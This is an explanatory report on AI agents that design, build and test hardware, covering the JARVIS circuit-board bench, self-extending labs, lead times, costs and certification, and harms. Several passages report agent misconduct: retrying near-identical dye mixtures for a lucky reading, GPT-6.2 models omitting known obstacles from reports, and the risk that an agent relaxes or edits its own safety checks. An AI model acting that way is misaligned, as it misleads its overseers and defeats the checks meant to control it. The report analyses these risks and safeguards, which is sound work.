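After a failed or mediocre result, the agent has to decide what to try next. If the design stays the same and only a few quantities change, engineers can use Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for choosing the next trial. It fits a model to the results so far to predict the outcome of each untried setting and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. A separate formula uses both to choose the next setting, and the new result is used to update the model.

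A common rule is to try the setting with the highest expected improvement. Suppose the best trial so far has an error of 10. The model predicts an error of 9 for setting A, with certainty, and an error of either 6 or 14 for setting B, with equal probability. The expected improvement is 1 for A and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for B, because a worse result counts as zero improvement. The rule therefore selects B, even though its average predicted error is higher.

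*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a Claude Opus 5 agent on a physical task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, and an instrument measured how much light each 250-microlitre mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 trials to match each of three target mixtures. The agent saw only numbered inputs and outputs and did not know that the task involved colour.

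| Target | Trials until a match, Bayesian optimization | Trials until a match, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent was faster on all three targets, but each method ran only once per target. Part of its lead may come from the starting mixtures. The Bayesian method started with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose five informative ones, first equal parts of everything and then each liquid alone. By the end, the Bayesian method had come closer to the second target than the agent had. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the robot, although this gives them no obvious reason to prefer either method.

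The choice of method made little difference to the time per trial. The agent took 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture and the Bayesian method took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure each mixture. The agent's three runs cost $20.83 in model fees.

Once the agent judged that only measurement noise separated its mixtures from the target, it also repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. On the third target it ran simulations to work out how best to do this, though without success. This would be a problem in product testing. Suppose a logger draws 0.0255 milliamperes against a budget of 0.025, and the meter's readings vary by 0.001. If the agent measures often enough and reports only the lowest value, the logger will appear to meet its budget. The report would be misleading even though each reading was genuine, so the test plan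 should require the average of all readings.

Studies with more data are less favourable to agents. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on seven existing data sets, from protein design to catalysts. When a model chose an experiment, the researchers looked up the outcome in the data. Models beat the best statistical method on two of the data sets, but no setup clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven.

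The models overreacted to new results and stayed too close to what they had already tried. They mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their reasoning, yet rarely chose the options they knew least about. A statistical tool that showed them the uncertainty helped only partly. This weakness may have mattered less in the dye experiment, which had only three quantities to vary and a smooth response that simple curves could describe.

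Earlier models appeared to have the opposite fault. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that language-model agents did equally well when the researchers replaced the true results with shuffled ones, so the agents were not learning from the experiments. Akke and colleagues used different models and tasks, so comparing the two studies does not directly measure progress, but both are reasons to check whether an agent bases its next design on its last measurement.

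Combining agents with Bayesian optimization may work better than using either alone. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes the two as complementary and cites work in which an agent's first suggestions improved the statistical search. In some settings of that work, however, the agent alone did at least as well as the combination.

Hardware projects can use both approaches. Bayesian optimization could find how long the logger's sensor should stay on to give accurate readings for the least energy, because that involves adjusting known quantities. It could not discover that the sensor was wired incorrectly, or replace spoked wheels with whegs, unless somebody had included those options in the search.

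## Benches that an agent runs without human hands

A hired person who finds the logger's board crooked in its holder will straighten it before soldering, but a machine will solder it crooked unless a sensor detects the problem and a program responds. An agent that works through machines has to know where every object on the bench is and check each step itself, though it doesn't have to write instructions for a worker or ask for photographs as proof.

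JARVIS, the circuit-board agent at the University of Georgia, is the most complete example for electronics. Its bench has a robot arm, a printer that draws circuits in silver ink and deposits solder paste, a pick-and-place machine and two measuring instruments. Claude Opus 5.5 does the reasoning, and programs it wrote earlier drive the machines. Zhou and colleagues did not modify the machines. A person would normally change the printer's tool heads, but here the arm does it, eight times per board.

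The language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the agent stores what it learns about each machine in files. These contain the machine's limits, the procedures that have worked, and past failures with their causes and fixes. When a new machine is added to the bench, the agent may at first only read its status. It cannot move the machine until the files list an emergency stop, limits and a safe position, none of them based only on assumption.

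### Scanning the bench and rehearsing the build

To build its digital twin of the bench, the agent moves a 3D scanner on the arm's wrist to several viewpoints and merges the scans. The scans show mostly the tops of the machines, so the agent fits a complete computer model of each machine to the matching part of the scan. It scans the bench again before every run and stops if a machine is not where the twin shows it.

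The twin runs the same control programs as the real bench. If a program would drive the arm into the printer, the simulated arm hits the simulated printer first. The twin also predicts heat, timing and the circuit's behaviour. For example, it calculates how long the aluminium carrier holding the board must cool before the arm can grip it.

The task was to remove 60-hertz mains hum from a signal. The agent set the numerical requirements itself and wrote them as a program that gives a pass or fail for each check. It chose a twin-T filter, a standard network of resistors (R) and capacitors (C) that blocks signals around one frequency:

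f = 1 ÷ (2πRC) = 1 ÷ (2π × 26,400 ohms × 0.0000001 farads) = 60.29 hertz

The agent then simulated 300 boards, varying the part values within their tolerances. Every simulated board reduced the hum by at least 43 decibels. The requirement was 40 decibels, which means cutting the hum's voltage to a hundredth.

The agent divided the build and test into 42 steps and rehearsed them all in the twin. This exposed five defects, which it corrected before using any material.

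| Defect | Consequence on the real bench | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Test frequencies too far apart near 60 hertz | A correct board would fail | More test frequencies near 60 hertz |
| Lines that start the ink flowing lay across the circuit | 120 of 548 strokes would cross the tracks | Two small marks on the board, which shifted the lines to an empty area |
| Ink and paste layers needed the same outline for alignment | Paste could miss the pads | The same two marks on both layers |
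| Capacitors too narrow for the default nozzle | The machine might not place them properly | A finer nozzle |
| The no-entry zone around the printer did not follow the printer's state | The zone would block tool changes or fail to protect the printer | A zone that opens only when the printer is ready for a tool change |

The badly spaced test frequencies could have misled the agent most. It had planned 25 frequencies, with none between 56.2 and 68.1 hertz. With that gap, even a correct board would have shown a reduction of only 29 decibels, and the agent would have redesigned a working circuit.

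Zhou and colleagues estimate that each defect would have wasted at least one board, but they built no uncorrected boards to confirm this.

### The run of 2 hours 39 minutes

A person typed one sentence agreeing to the agent's plan. Over the next 2 hours 39 minutes, the agent built and tested the board and loaded the next blank one without anyone touching the machines or software.

The arm set a blank board on the printer's bed. A probe touched the board at many points to map its height, so the printer could keep the ink nozzle at a constant distance from the surface. After printing, the bed heated to 240 °C for 12 minutes to harden the ink. After another height map, the printer put a dot of solder paste on each pad. The pick-and-place machine set down four resistors, four capacitors and six gold contact discs, and the bed heated the board again to melt the solder.

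The agent handled two faults during the run. When the printer failed to recognise a tool head, the agent had the arm remove and reseat it until the printer recognised it. Later, the control that positions the circuit on the board stopped responding. The agent found that the circuit was within 0.2 millimetres of its target and decided to carry on, as an experienced worker might have, but nobody reviewed that decision.

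The arm worked for 33 minutes of the run, while heating and cooling took 93, so a faster model would have saved little time. The agent proposed cooling the bed with a fan.

### The filter failed one of its own checks

For the test, the arm pressed a head with six contacts onto the board. A real-time simulator, which can generate and record signals, sent sine waves at 96 frequencies through the filter.

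| Check | Limit | Twin's prediction | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency reduced most | 59–61 Hz | 60.29 Hz | 60.29 Hz | Pass |
| Reduction at 60 Hz | At least 40 dB | 52.4 dB | 50.6 dB | Pass |
| Loss at 1 Hz | At most 0.6 dB | 0.47 dB | 1.29 dB | Fail |
| Loss at 10,000 Hz | At most 0.6 dB | 0.02 dB | 0.16 dB | Pass |
| Lower edge of the blocked band | 14.7 Hz ± 10% | 14.7 Hz | 15.3 Hz | Pass |
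| Upper edge of the blocked band | 257.6 Hz ± 10% | 257.6 Hz | 263.8 Hz | Pass |

The filter cut the hum by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original voltage, well below the required 1/100. But the agent's own rule required a board to pass every check, and this one failed because it lost 14% of the signal's voltage at 1 hertz, twice the limit. Zhou and colleagues report the failure in their results but mention only the hum reduction in their abstract.

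The agent traced the loss to the current that flowed from the filter's output. At very low frequencies the signal passes through two resistors with a combined resistance of 52.8 kilohms, and any current drawn from the output lowers the voltage there. The fraction that remains is

load ÷ (load + 52.8)

where the load is the resistance connected to the output, in kilohms. The agent had assumed 909 kilohms for its instruments, which would leave 94.5% of the voltage. The measurements fitted a load of about 340 kilohms, which leaves 86.6%.

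The difference could come from current leaking across the board or from the simulator's input resistance. The agent had counted 1 megohm between the input's terminals, but the documentation also lists 500 kilohms to ground. If one terminal is grounded, these two resistances and the oscilloscope's 10 megohms combine in parallel to about 323 kilohms, close to the fitted value. The agent may therefore have built the board correctly but overlooked the 500 kilohms. Rehearsal could not have revealed this mistake, because the twin used the same incomplete value.

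For the next board, the agent divided every resistance by ten and multiplied every capacitance by ten. This keeps the filter at 60.29 hertz but makes the load matter much less, and the twin predicts a loss of only 0.15 decibels at 1 hertz. However, the new filter draws ten times as much current from its source. With a 10-volt signal it would need 15 milliamperes, the most the simulator's outputs can supply.

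Nobody had built this second board when Zhou and colleagues published their results on 20 November 2026. The agent used a real measurement to change the design, but it has not shown that the change works. Zhou and colleagues say that the agent's analysis and new design are both imperfect. They also compare the first board to the work of a capable newcomer, because some tracks take needless detours.

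The oscilloscope was supposed to provide a second reading at each of the 96 frequencies, but it provided only six because the agent's test program moved on before the oscilloscope had finished. The researchers later repeated the measurement and found that the two instruments agreed. Both instruments use the same test head and cable, so their agreement cannot rule out a fault in those parts.

### How much one run can show

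JARVIS has completed one reported run, on a simple circuit with a single layer of tracks and no drilled holes. The machines, ink, parts and blank boards were already in place, and a person stood by the arm's emergency stop throughout. The 2 hours 39 minutes exclude the design, the rehearsal and the earlier writing of the control programs. The temperature logger would be harder to make because it needs firmware, a case and a microcontroller with closely spaced pins.

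A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If each of the 42 steps worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of runs (0.99⁴²) would finish without a problem, but the first run would probably still succeed.

In a system called ENPIRE, agents at Nvidia write programs for robot arms, test them on the robots and keep the versions that work better. The tasks include cutting cable ties and installing graphics cards. According to Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia*, one agent took almost five hours to reach a 99% success rate, while eight agents working together took two.

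HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* explains that the 99% figure allows up to eight attempts at each part of a task. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries, because 1 − 0.56⁸ = 0.99. But each real attempt built on the last failure, so the first-try rate could be higher or lower than 44%. A robot can try again to insert a graphics card, but a badly printed circuit may ruin the board.

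ENPIRE's robots were also idle while the models read code or waited for answers. JARVIS did not have this problem, because the agent had checked all the arm's movements in the twin before the run.

Zhou and colleagues believe JARVIS is the first system in power electronics in which an agent closes the physical loop for circuit boards. A team at Rutgers makes a similar claim for a system that builds circuits on a breadboard, a reusable board that holds parts without solder. Agents design the circuit and check it in SPICE, and a machine then assembles it. Both claims can be true because JARVIS makes a new soldered board.

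### Limits in code and a record of every action

JARVIS's control programs limit the arm's speed, the bed's temperature and the heating time. They keep the arm out of zones around the machines and switch off the heater if the bed gets too hot, warms too slowly or stops reporting its temperature. During the electrical test, they hold the simulator's output within 2 volts. They also stop the test if the signal comes out more than 3 decibels stronger than it went in, since this filter cannot amplify.

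Before any action with an uncertain result, the agent must write down its goal, exact plan, expected result, stopping condition and the state of the bench. The control software blocks the action until all five are recorded. Afterwards, the agent records the outcome as a success, failure, partial result, aborted attempt or unverified result. It then adds what it learned to the machine's files, with a reference to the attempt.

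Zhou and colleagues call this record the attempt ledger. Because the agent has already stated what it expects, it cannot easily present a surprising result as the one it wanted. If a board is damaged, a researcher can also trace the fault to a particular decision.

Every fact in the files has a label giving its source, such as a measurement or a page in a manual. The agent may not move a machine based on an assumed value. This rule does not cover circuit predictions, so the assumed value of 909 kilohms could remain in the test plan.

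The main weakness is that the agent wrote the control programs and works in the same file store that holds them. The limits protect the bench from a mistaken command, but they might not stop an agent that edited the limits, depending on who else has to approve changes to those files. An emergency stop that a person operates does not have this weakness.

### When an agent relaxes a machine's own check

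The agent already adjusts one check in normal operation, the limit on how uneven a board can be. The printer's application will not print on a board that exceeds this limit, because a nozzle at the wrong height draws poor tracks. The agent keeps the limit strict for blank boards, where a large height difference between neighbouring points usually means the board is badly seated.

The printed tracks stand above the board's surface, so the strict limit used for blank boards could reject a good board. The agent raises the limit by the height of the printed layer before the solder paste goes on, then restores the strict limit after soldering for the next blank board. It chooses these values without human input and leaves the application's other checks in force.

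This is a sensible adjustment, and an engineer would probably make it too. But an agent trying only to finish the run could raise the same limit to get a crooked board past the check, and the printer would accept either change. One safeguard would be to let the agent choose values only within a range that a person has set. The software could also require a measurement of the printed layer's height before accepting a higher limit.

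### Laboratories that extend themselves

JARVIS learned to use a fixed set of machines for one kind of product. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identifies what a laboratory cannot yet do and develops the missing abilities. The project, by researchers in Toronto and Amsterdam, uses GPT-6 Astra. A user supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to its devices. The agent builds a digital twin, practises in it and, with the user's approval, continues by trial and error on the real machines.

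The agent learned to fit a plate of small wells into a tight holder by touch. If the plate met resistance too early, the arm moved it slightly sideways until the force dropped, then continued downwards. The agent also learned to open the drawer of a chemical analysis instrument. It first pulled with magnets the researchers had attached, but the magnets came loose, so it hooked one finger of the gripper behind the drawer's front panel.

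The agent modelled how liquid moves through the tubing of RoboChem-Flex, an existing machine that runs reactions in thin tubes. In twelve new tests lasting five to ten minutes each, its predictions of the liquid's travel time were off by less than 1.4 seconds.

Reasoning through each movement was too slow for a chemistry experiment, so once a procedure had worked repeatedly, the agent saved it as a fixed script. The script runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens.

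The main experiment made quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour of light they emit. The agent planned 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, each in two wells of a 96-well plate. A person approved the plan before the run. The agent then wrote the liquid-handling program, tested it in a simulator and locked the file with a hash, the kind of short code that AP2 uses to detect a changed basket. Software that checked the file before it reached the liquid-handling robot rejected any version with a different hash.

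The program sent 236 commands to the robot. The arm then moved the plate through 19 stages, first to a machine that sealed it and then to an instrument that heated it and measured its light. Over eight hours at 60 °C, some wells began to glow. In one well, the light's peak wavelength shifted from 520 to 560 nanometres, a sign that crystals were growing. The result fits what chemists already know about the reaction, so it is better evidence of the agent's laboratory skills than of its ability to discover things. Bai and colleagues do not describe a second plate based on these results.

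The hash guarantees that the robot runs the same file the agent checked, but not that the file is right or that all 236 commands follow the plan the person approved. The simulator can catch some mistakes in the file, such as running out of water or pipette tips. But if a person had filled the source plate in the wrong order, the robot would still have run the program and mixed the wrong liquids.

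### What the twin missed and what people still did

Inaccurate measurements make a twin unreliable. In another experiment the agent designed a plastic holder for three vials, 3D-printed it and had the arm install it. The twin's estimate of the finished holder's position on the printer was off by about 12 millimetres, while the slot left only 0.25 millimetres of clearance on each side. The agent corrected the estimate with a camera and used force sensing to guide the holder into the slot.

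The program that drives the arm in the quantum-dot laboratory limits the speed and acceleration of the arm's joints but does not check for collisions. The agent checks for them beforehand in the twin, so the arm could still hit an object that is missing from the twin. Force sensors offer some protection. In a simulated collision with a drawer, the force after one second was 7 newtons with the automatic stop and 20 newtons without it. Bai and colleagues warn against relying on the model to refuse unsafe instructions, citing tests in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions on real robots.

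People still did a good deal of the work. They prepared the chemical solutions and filled the source plate by hand, and an operator helped determine how deep a needle should go because the cameras could not show it. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not detect the failure. When several agents disagreed, they sometimes repeated the same exchange until a person settled the disagreement.

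Bai and colleagues say their system can start from an empty room, but all their physical experiments used existing laboratories. The agent designed layouts and moved samples between workstations and floors only in simulation. The researchers report no case in which it bought equipment. The vial holder was a real addition to the laboratory, but the agent made it on a printer that was already there.

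## How time, cost and certification slow the loop

JARVIS began its run with its materials already on the bench, but someone building the temperature logger has to order parts and boards and wait for them, then wait again if the first board fails. How long the project takes depends on how long each wait lasts and how often a build fails.

### Expected time to a working device

Let p be the chance that a build passes its test. If attempts are independent, it takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average to get a pass, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a four. Each attempt repeats the whole cycle, so

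expected time = (design + delivery + build + test) ÷ p

Suppose the logger's design takes 1 day, delivery 10 days, the build 1 day and the test 1 day, and half of all builds pass. Each attempt then takes 13 days, and the average time to a passing build is 13 ÷ 0.5 = 26 days. Half of such projects would finish in 13 days, and one in eight would need more than 39.

| Change to the project | Calculation | Expected days |
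|---|---|---|
| None | 13 ÷ 0.5 | 26 |
| Design takes one hour | 12.04 ÷ 0.5 | 24 |
| 90% of builds pass | 13 ÷ 0.9 | 14 |
| Three variants built at once | 13 ÷ 0.875 | 15 |

Faster design hardly helps here because design takes only one of the 13 days. But if an engineer needed ten days for the design, the project would take (10 + 10 + 1 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 44 days, and an agent that did the design in one day would save 18 of them. Making that agent even faster would save at most two more.

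An agent therefore has good reason to spend longer checking a design. One extra day of simulation and data-sheet reading lengthens each cycle from 13 days to 14, but if it raises the pass rate from 50% to just 54%, the expected time to a pass falls slightly, from 26 days (13 ÷ 0.50) to about 25.9 (14 ÷ 0.54).

Building three variants at once works because only one has to pass. The chance that all three fail is 0.5³ = 0.125, so 87.5% of rounds produce a working logger. Each round costs three times as much to build, but the project needs fewer rounds, so the average number of builds rises only from 2 to 3.4.

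### Variants that fail together

The three variants are independent only if they fail for different reasons. If the agent misread the sensor's data sheet and drew the same wrong footprint in all three, all three will fail. The board factory is unlikely to notice. According to Altium's *What Every PCB Buyer Should Know About Buying Assemblies*, fabricators check whether they can make a board but do not check that its footprints match the parts.

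Suppose the variants share an assumption that has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and that each variant passes two times in three if the assumption is right. A single variant still passes half the time, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. But three variants now produce a working logger in only 72% of first rounds, instead of 87.5%. If the assumption is wrong, the agent will keep ordering boards that cannot work until it questions the assumption.

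RoboBuilder's first fifteen robots all relied on the same inaccurate simulator, and all of them failed. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all fifteen would fail about once in 33,000 tries. An agent can reduce the risk of every variant failing together by making them differ where it is least certain, for example by using two different sensors. It can also have someone measure the sensor before it orders the boards, as Svensson did with the synthesizer's parts.

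Later attempts can also be more likely to pass than the first, because a measured failure should improve the next design. If the first build has a 50% chance of passing and each later one has a 90% chance, the expected time falls from 26 days to about 20. The formula also overstates the delay from a firmware bug, because fixing one usually doesn't require a new delivery.

### Boards, assembly and shipping

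Ten days is a realistic delivery time for a simple board from China. Altium's *How to Vet a PCB Manufacturer Without Slowing Your Build Schedule* gives 20 business days as the standard time for a rigid prototype board, and 1 to 15 days for faster services. The factory JLCPCB starts assembly as soon as the bare boards are ready and, according to its *PCB Assembly FAQs*, finishes 90% of assembly orders within 24 hours and the rest within 48. NextPCB's *What delivery methods can I choose?* allows three to seven working days for delivery by DHL and 15 to 30 by Hongkong Post.

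A logger board that takes one to three days to make, one or two to assemble and three to seven to ship would arrive in 5 to 12 working days. With the standard service, the bare board alone would take about 28 calendar days. Even without assembly and shipping, the expected project time would rise to (1 + 28 + 1 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 62 days.

JLCPCB fits only parts that match its own library, so a customer who wants a different sensor may have to send it to the factory first. An agent can avoid this delay by choosing parts from the library when it draws the schematic.

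Local factories save most of the shipping time. San Francisco Circuits' *PCB Prototype Services* offers fabrication and assembly in 48 hours for boards with up to six layers. CircuitHub's *3-Day Assembly Service* includes buying the parts but not shipping, and the company warns that times vary with the project and the factory's workload. Ponoko, a US manufacturer, advertises assembled boards in six days and other custom parts within hours. These are sales claims, and a machined case with tight tolerances could take much longer than a simple part. If a local supplier delivered the logger's board in three days, the expected time would fall from 26 days to 12.

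An automated bench can eliminate deliveries between attempts if it has the parts in stock. JARVIS built and tested its filter in 2 hours 39 minutes. With an hour of design per attempt, a project with a 50% pass rate would take about seven hours on average. This estimate applies only to boards as simple as the filter and excludes rehearsal.

### Set-up charges and minimum orders

A factory has to prepare its machines for each new design, so part of the price is the same for one board as for fifty. JLCPCB's minimum order of five boards is typical, according to Silicon Chip's *How to Design PCBs, Part 3* (2026), because making fewer is not worthwhile for the manufacturer. According to JLCPCB's *How do I place a PCB order?*, five two-layer boards of up to 10 by 10 centimetres can still cost as little as $2.

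Assembly costs more. The fees in JLCPCB's *PCB Assembly Cost* give a rough price for five loggers, if each has 60 machine-soldered joints and three chips that workers must load onto the machine specially:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Set-up | $8.18 |
| Stencil for the solder paste | $1.53 |
| Loading three special parts, at $3.07 each | $9.21 |
| 300 solder joints, at $0.0016 each | $0.48 |
| Total for assembly | $19.40 |

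Components and shipping are extra. Only 48 cents of the total depends on the number of joints, so a second round with the same design costs almost as much as the first, even if the customer needs just one board. The factory's more flexible service, which handles finer parts, charges $25.56 to set up one side of the board and $51.12 for both.

Assembling three variants would cost about $58 if they were ordered separately, but about $37 if they shared one panel and used the same special parts, because the customer would pay for the stencil and the loading only once. At these prices, building variants in parallel is a cheap way to save a week.

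The minimum order of five boards also helps the agent diagnose faults. If only one of the five identical boards draws too much current, the soldering is probably at fault. If all five do, the agent should suspect the design or something else the boards have in common. The four spares don't let the agent test different designs, though, because they contain the same design errors as the first board.

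### Shortages of boards and chips

Demand from AI data centres has made some boards and chips much harder to obtain in 2026. In March, the German board manufacturer ILFA said the wait for FR-4, the standard board material, had grown from a few days to about four weeks. According to Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend as material shortages and AI demand strain supply* (2026), many factories had backlogs of three to four months and increasingly decided case by case whether to take rush orders.

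The shortage is worst for circuit boards with many layers. *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026), an alert from the Global Electronics Association, the industry's trade body, reports waits of 16 to 20 weeks or more for these boards. Orders for boards rose 56.1% in the year to September, but shipments rose only 13.3%. The association expects little relief before mid-2028. It is also asking governments for subsidies, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

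News reports of 30-month waits need more caution because TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* traces the figure to one unnamed supplier's description of some orders. The article also cites a Broadcom director who said in April that waits had grown from six weeks to six months. A two-layer logger board needs far less material and factory time than a 40-layer server board, but it could still be affected indirectly because some manufacturers have told customers they will stop making standard boards to concentrate on AI servers.

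For chips, the wait depends mostly on whether a distributor has them in stock. In ETN's *Komponenttipula pahenee ensi vuonna*, Mike Slater of the distributor DigiKey says that some parts now take 30 to 50 weeks to arrive from their makers. The shortage has spread from memory to power components, analogue chips and ceramic capacitors. DigiKey is building up stock and limiting how much of a scarce part each customer can buy, which helps customers who need only a few.

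Most of the logger's parts should be easier to find. The distributor Sourceability reported in June that supplies of sensors and embedded processors were generally balanced, though memory was available only by allocation (*Constraints Squeeze the Chip Market as Geopolitics and AI Impact Lead Times*, 2026). The supply of microcontrollers is less certain. The head of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics gave waits of 10 to 28 weeks in March, according to ETN's *Ledtider och priser drar iväg*.

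Suppose the logger's memory chip takes 20 weeks to arrive. If the agent orders one chip per attempt, the expected time is (1 + 140 + 1 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 286 days. If it orders several at the start, it waits 20 weeks only once, and the expected time falls to 143 + 13 = 156 days. Redesigning the board around a memory chip that is in stock would bring the expected time back to 26 days. An agent that can redraw a board in a day makes such substitutions much quicker, although the new chip needs the same checks as any other replacement.

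### Radio and safety certification

A prototype logger can work in its owner's greenhouse without certification, but a company that wants to sell it in the United States must meet the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules for radio emissions. These rules also apply to devices without a transmitter, because any digital circuit gives off some radio noise. The manufacturer can declare that such a device complies, but a transmitter, such as a Bluetooth link that sends the temperature to a phone, needs a certificate from an approved body.

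The price of certification depends largely on who designed the radio. A pre-certified module is a small ready-made board whose radio has already passed the tests. The table compares prices from Compliance Testing's *How Much Does FCC Certification Cost?* with figures from MarkReady's *What pre-certified modules are*. Compliance Testing is a laboratory that sells these tests, and MarkReady is a weaker source.

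| Version of the logger | Price, Compliance Testing | Price, MarkReady | Duration, MarkReady |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio | $1,900–5,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Pre-certified Bluetooth module | $4,900–10,000 | $2,500–5,500 | 3–6 weeks |
| Own Bluetooth circuit | $7,900–12,000 | $8,000–20,000 or more | 6–16 weeks |

Compliance Testing's *Get FCC Certification for Your Device* promises certification within a month. Autodesk's *FCC Requirements for Electronics Design and PCB*, an older guide, gives four to six weeks but mentions laboratories that took ten months. Finding a laboratory can also take time. The electronics company SparkFun writes in *Getting a Module FCC Certified* that replies to its first enquiries arrived over several weeks, and that some laboratories seemed too large to care about its business. An agent could send enquiries to many laboratories at once, but it would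 still have to wait for their replies.

Safety tests, such as those for batteries, add to the cost of certification. Predictable Designs' *How Much Does It Cost to Certify an Electronic Product?* explains that the total depends on the product, the countries where the company will sell it and the laboratory. In MarkReady's *What you will actually pay*, an engineer reports paying a Chinese laboratory $7,000 to $8,000 for a Bluetooth device's US and European approvals, hazardous-substance checks and battery tests, which took three weeks. That figure comes from one unverified forum post, so it is only a rough guide.

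A device can also fail certification. Compliance Testing warns that even if a product uses a pre-certified module, other parts of its circuit may emit too much radio energy. Suppose certification takes 30 days, 70% of devices pass, and each failure means developing another working board before trying again. The expected time from first design to certificate is then (26 + 30) ÷ 0.7 = 80 days. Cutting design to an hour would save only about three days. Raising the pass rate to 90% would save 18, so it could be worth renting test equipment to check for excess emissions before certification.

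Certification also makes later improvements more expensive. According to MarkReady, any change to a custom radio's design requires a new test, while a device with a pre-certified module needs one only if the rest of the device changes significantly. The module costs nearly $3 more per unit, but it lets an agent revise much of the device without paying for the radio tests again.

### How far money can shorten the wait

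One view is that physics and institutions largely fix these delays. Solder needs time to melt and cool, even on an automated bench like JARVIS's. Someone has to wait out the winter to find out whether condensation corrodes the logger, or use a humidity chamber, which may not reproduce greenhouse conditions. Designing a product faster does not shorten the queue at a certification laboratory. The Global Electronics Association likewise argues that the main risk for manufacturers is availability, not price.

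The opposing view is that money, parallel work and better first designs can remove most of the delay. The logger example supports this for prototypes. If design takes an hour, a local factory delivers in three days and the pass rate is 90%, the expected time is (0.04 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 0.9 = 5.6 days, about a fifth of the original 26 days. None of these changes requires a new kind of factory.

The 90% pass rate is the least certain of these values. All three of Anthropic's boards worked without circuit changes, but even if the true pass rate were only 50%, three successes in a row would happen one time in eight. OpenAI's device needed several rounds of revision for manufacturing. According to Diario TI, OpenAI plans to turn the faults behind those revisions into requirements for its next models, so the pass rate may improve. Nobody has yet measured it across many ordinary projects.

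A large buyer can pay to shorten its own wait, but the payment does not produce more parts until someone builds and equips a new production line. In Evertiq's *Electronic components market* (2026), Jacek Małecki, who runs a Polish component supplier, describes how large customers reserve a chip factory's capacity for years and even pay for its expansion. The factory then has to give its other customers fewer chips or make them wait longer. Amazon went further in September and bought a stake of about $48 million in a Taiwanese board manufacturer, according to TechRadar.

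New production lines are slow to arrive because they face shortages too. TechRadar cites the chairman of Unimicron, a circuit board manufacturer, as saying that some production equipment now takes 30 months to deliver. The Global Electronics Association adds that a new factory would still compete for the same scarce glass fabric, resin and copper foil.

Someone who needs five simple loggers can avoid most of the delay at a modest price. A company that wants to sell 100,000 loggers with radios, or to build servers with 40-layer boards, has much less control over the schedule. Faster design by agents could lengthen the queues if many more people start ordering prototypes from the same factories.

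## How such agents could cause serious harm

Agents that design and order hardware could cause serious harm if the devices are faulty, if people use the agents to make weapons, if the agents exceed their instructions, or if they direct human labour on a scale that changes who holds power. Agents shorten design work and let people without engineering training start projects they could not have attempted before. A ten-day wait for a circuit board gives people time to notice a design mistake or ask what the board is for. No agent-run hardware project is known to have seriously injured anyone, so most of the evidence comes from related fields such as software security and biology.

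### Accidents from faulty devices

A faulty device hurts someone only if the fault is dangerous, nobody competent catches it, and the device stores or controls enough energy to do damage. The temperature logger runs on a coin cell, so a fault would normally spoil only its records. But its owner might later ask the agent to add a switch that turns on an electric heater when the greenhouse gets cold. A firmware bug that misreads temperatures below freezing could then leave the heater off all night, or leave it running until something nearby catches fire.

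Language models make dangerous mistakes with hardware. Following a chatbot's wiring instructions blew every fuse in Samuel Beek's house, and agents on a radio bench transmitted at up to 80 times the requested power. An agent may also fail to mention a problem it ran into. OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company is still investigating the causes. In a hardware project, such an agent might learn that the heater's safety cut-out never arrived, tell the worker to build the switch without it, and report only that the switch works.

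Many users of one model could also end up with the same fault. Suppose 10,000 people build a heater switch. If each relied on a different engineer with a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake, about 100 switches would be dangerous. If everyone relied on one model with a 1% chance of misreading the crucial data sheet, there would be a 99% chance that no switches were dangerous and a 1% chance that all 10,000 were. The average is 100 in both cases, but the shared mistake could produce about a hundred times as many dangerous switches at once. A model's answers vary between users, so real faults would be less widely shared than in this example. The developer could also correct a shared fault for future users, but not in switches already installed.

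All three of Anthropic's devices worked without electrical modifications, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) also reports. This is reassuring, but three devices are too few to establish a failure rate, and injuries should be much rarer than failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one design in 1,000 injures someone, a company would need to follow about 3,000 designs and see no injuries.

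The best argument against worrying much about this route is that people already build and buy dangerous devices without agents. An amateur who wants a heater switch might otherwise copy a diagram from a forum, and an agent that reads the whole data sheet could well produce a safer design. Companies also must safety-test the products they sell, although someone building a switch for their own greenhouse can skip the tests. Nobody has compared injury rates with and without agents. Even if agents made each project safer, total accidents could rise because people took on more projects. For example, if agents halved the risk per project and tripled the number of projects, accidents would rise by half.

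### People who use the loop to make weapons

Someone who wants to make a weapon may lack the knowledge, parts or helpers. An agent that can design hardware, buy parts and hire people could in principle help with all three without anyone else involved learning what the work is for. This would require a capable agent, safeguards that fail to stop it, and suppliers and workers who do not notice.

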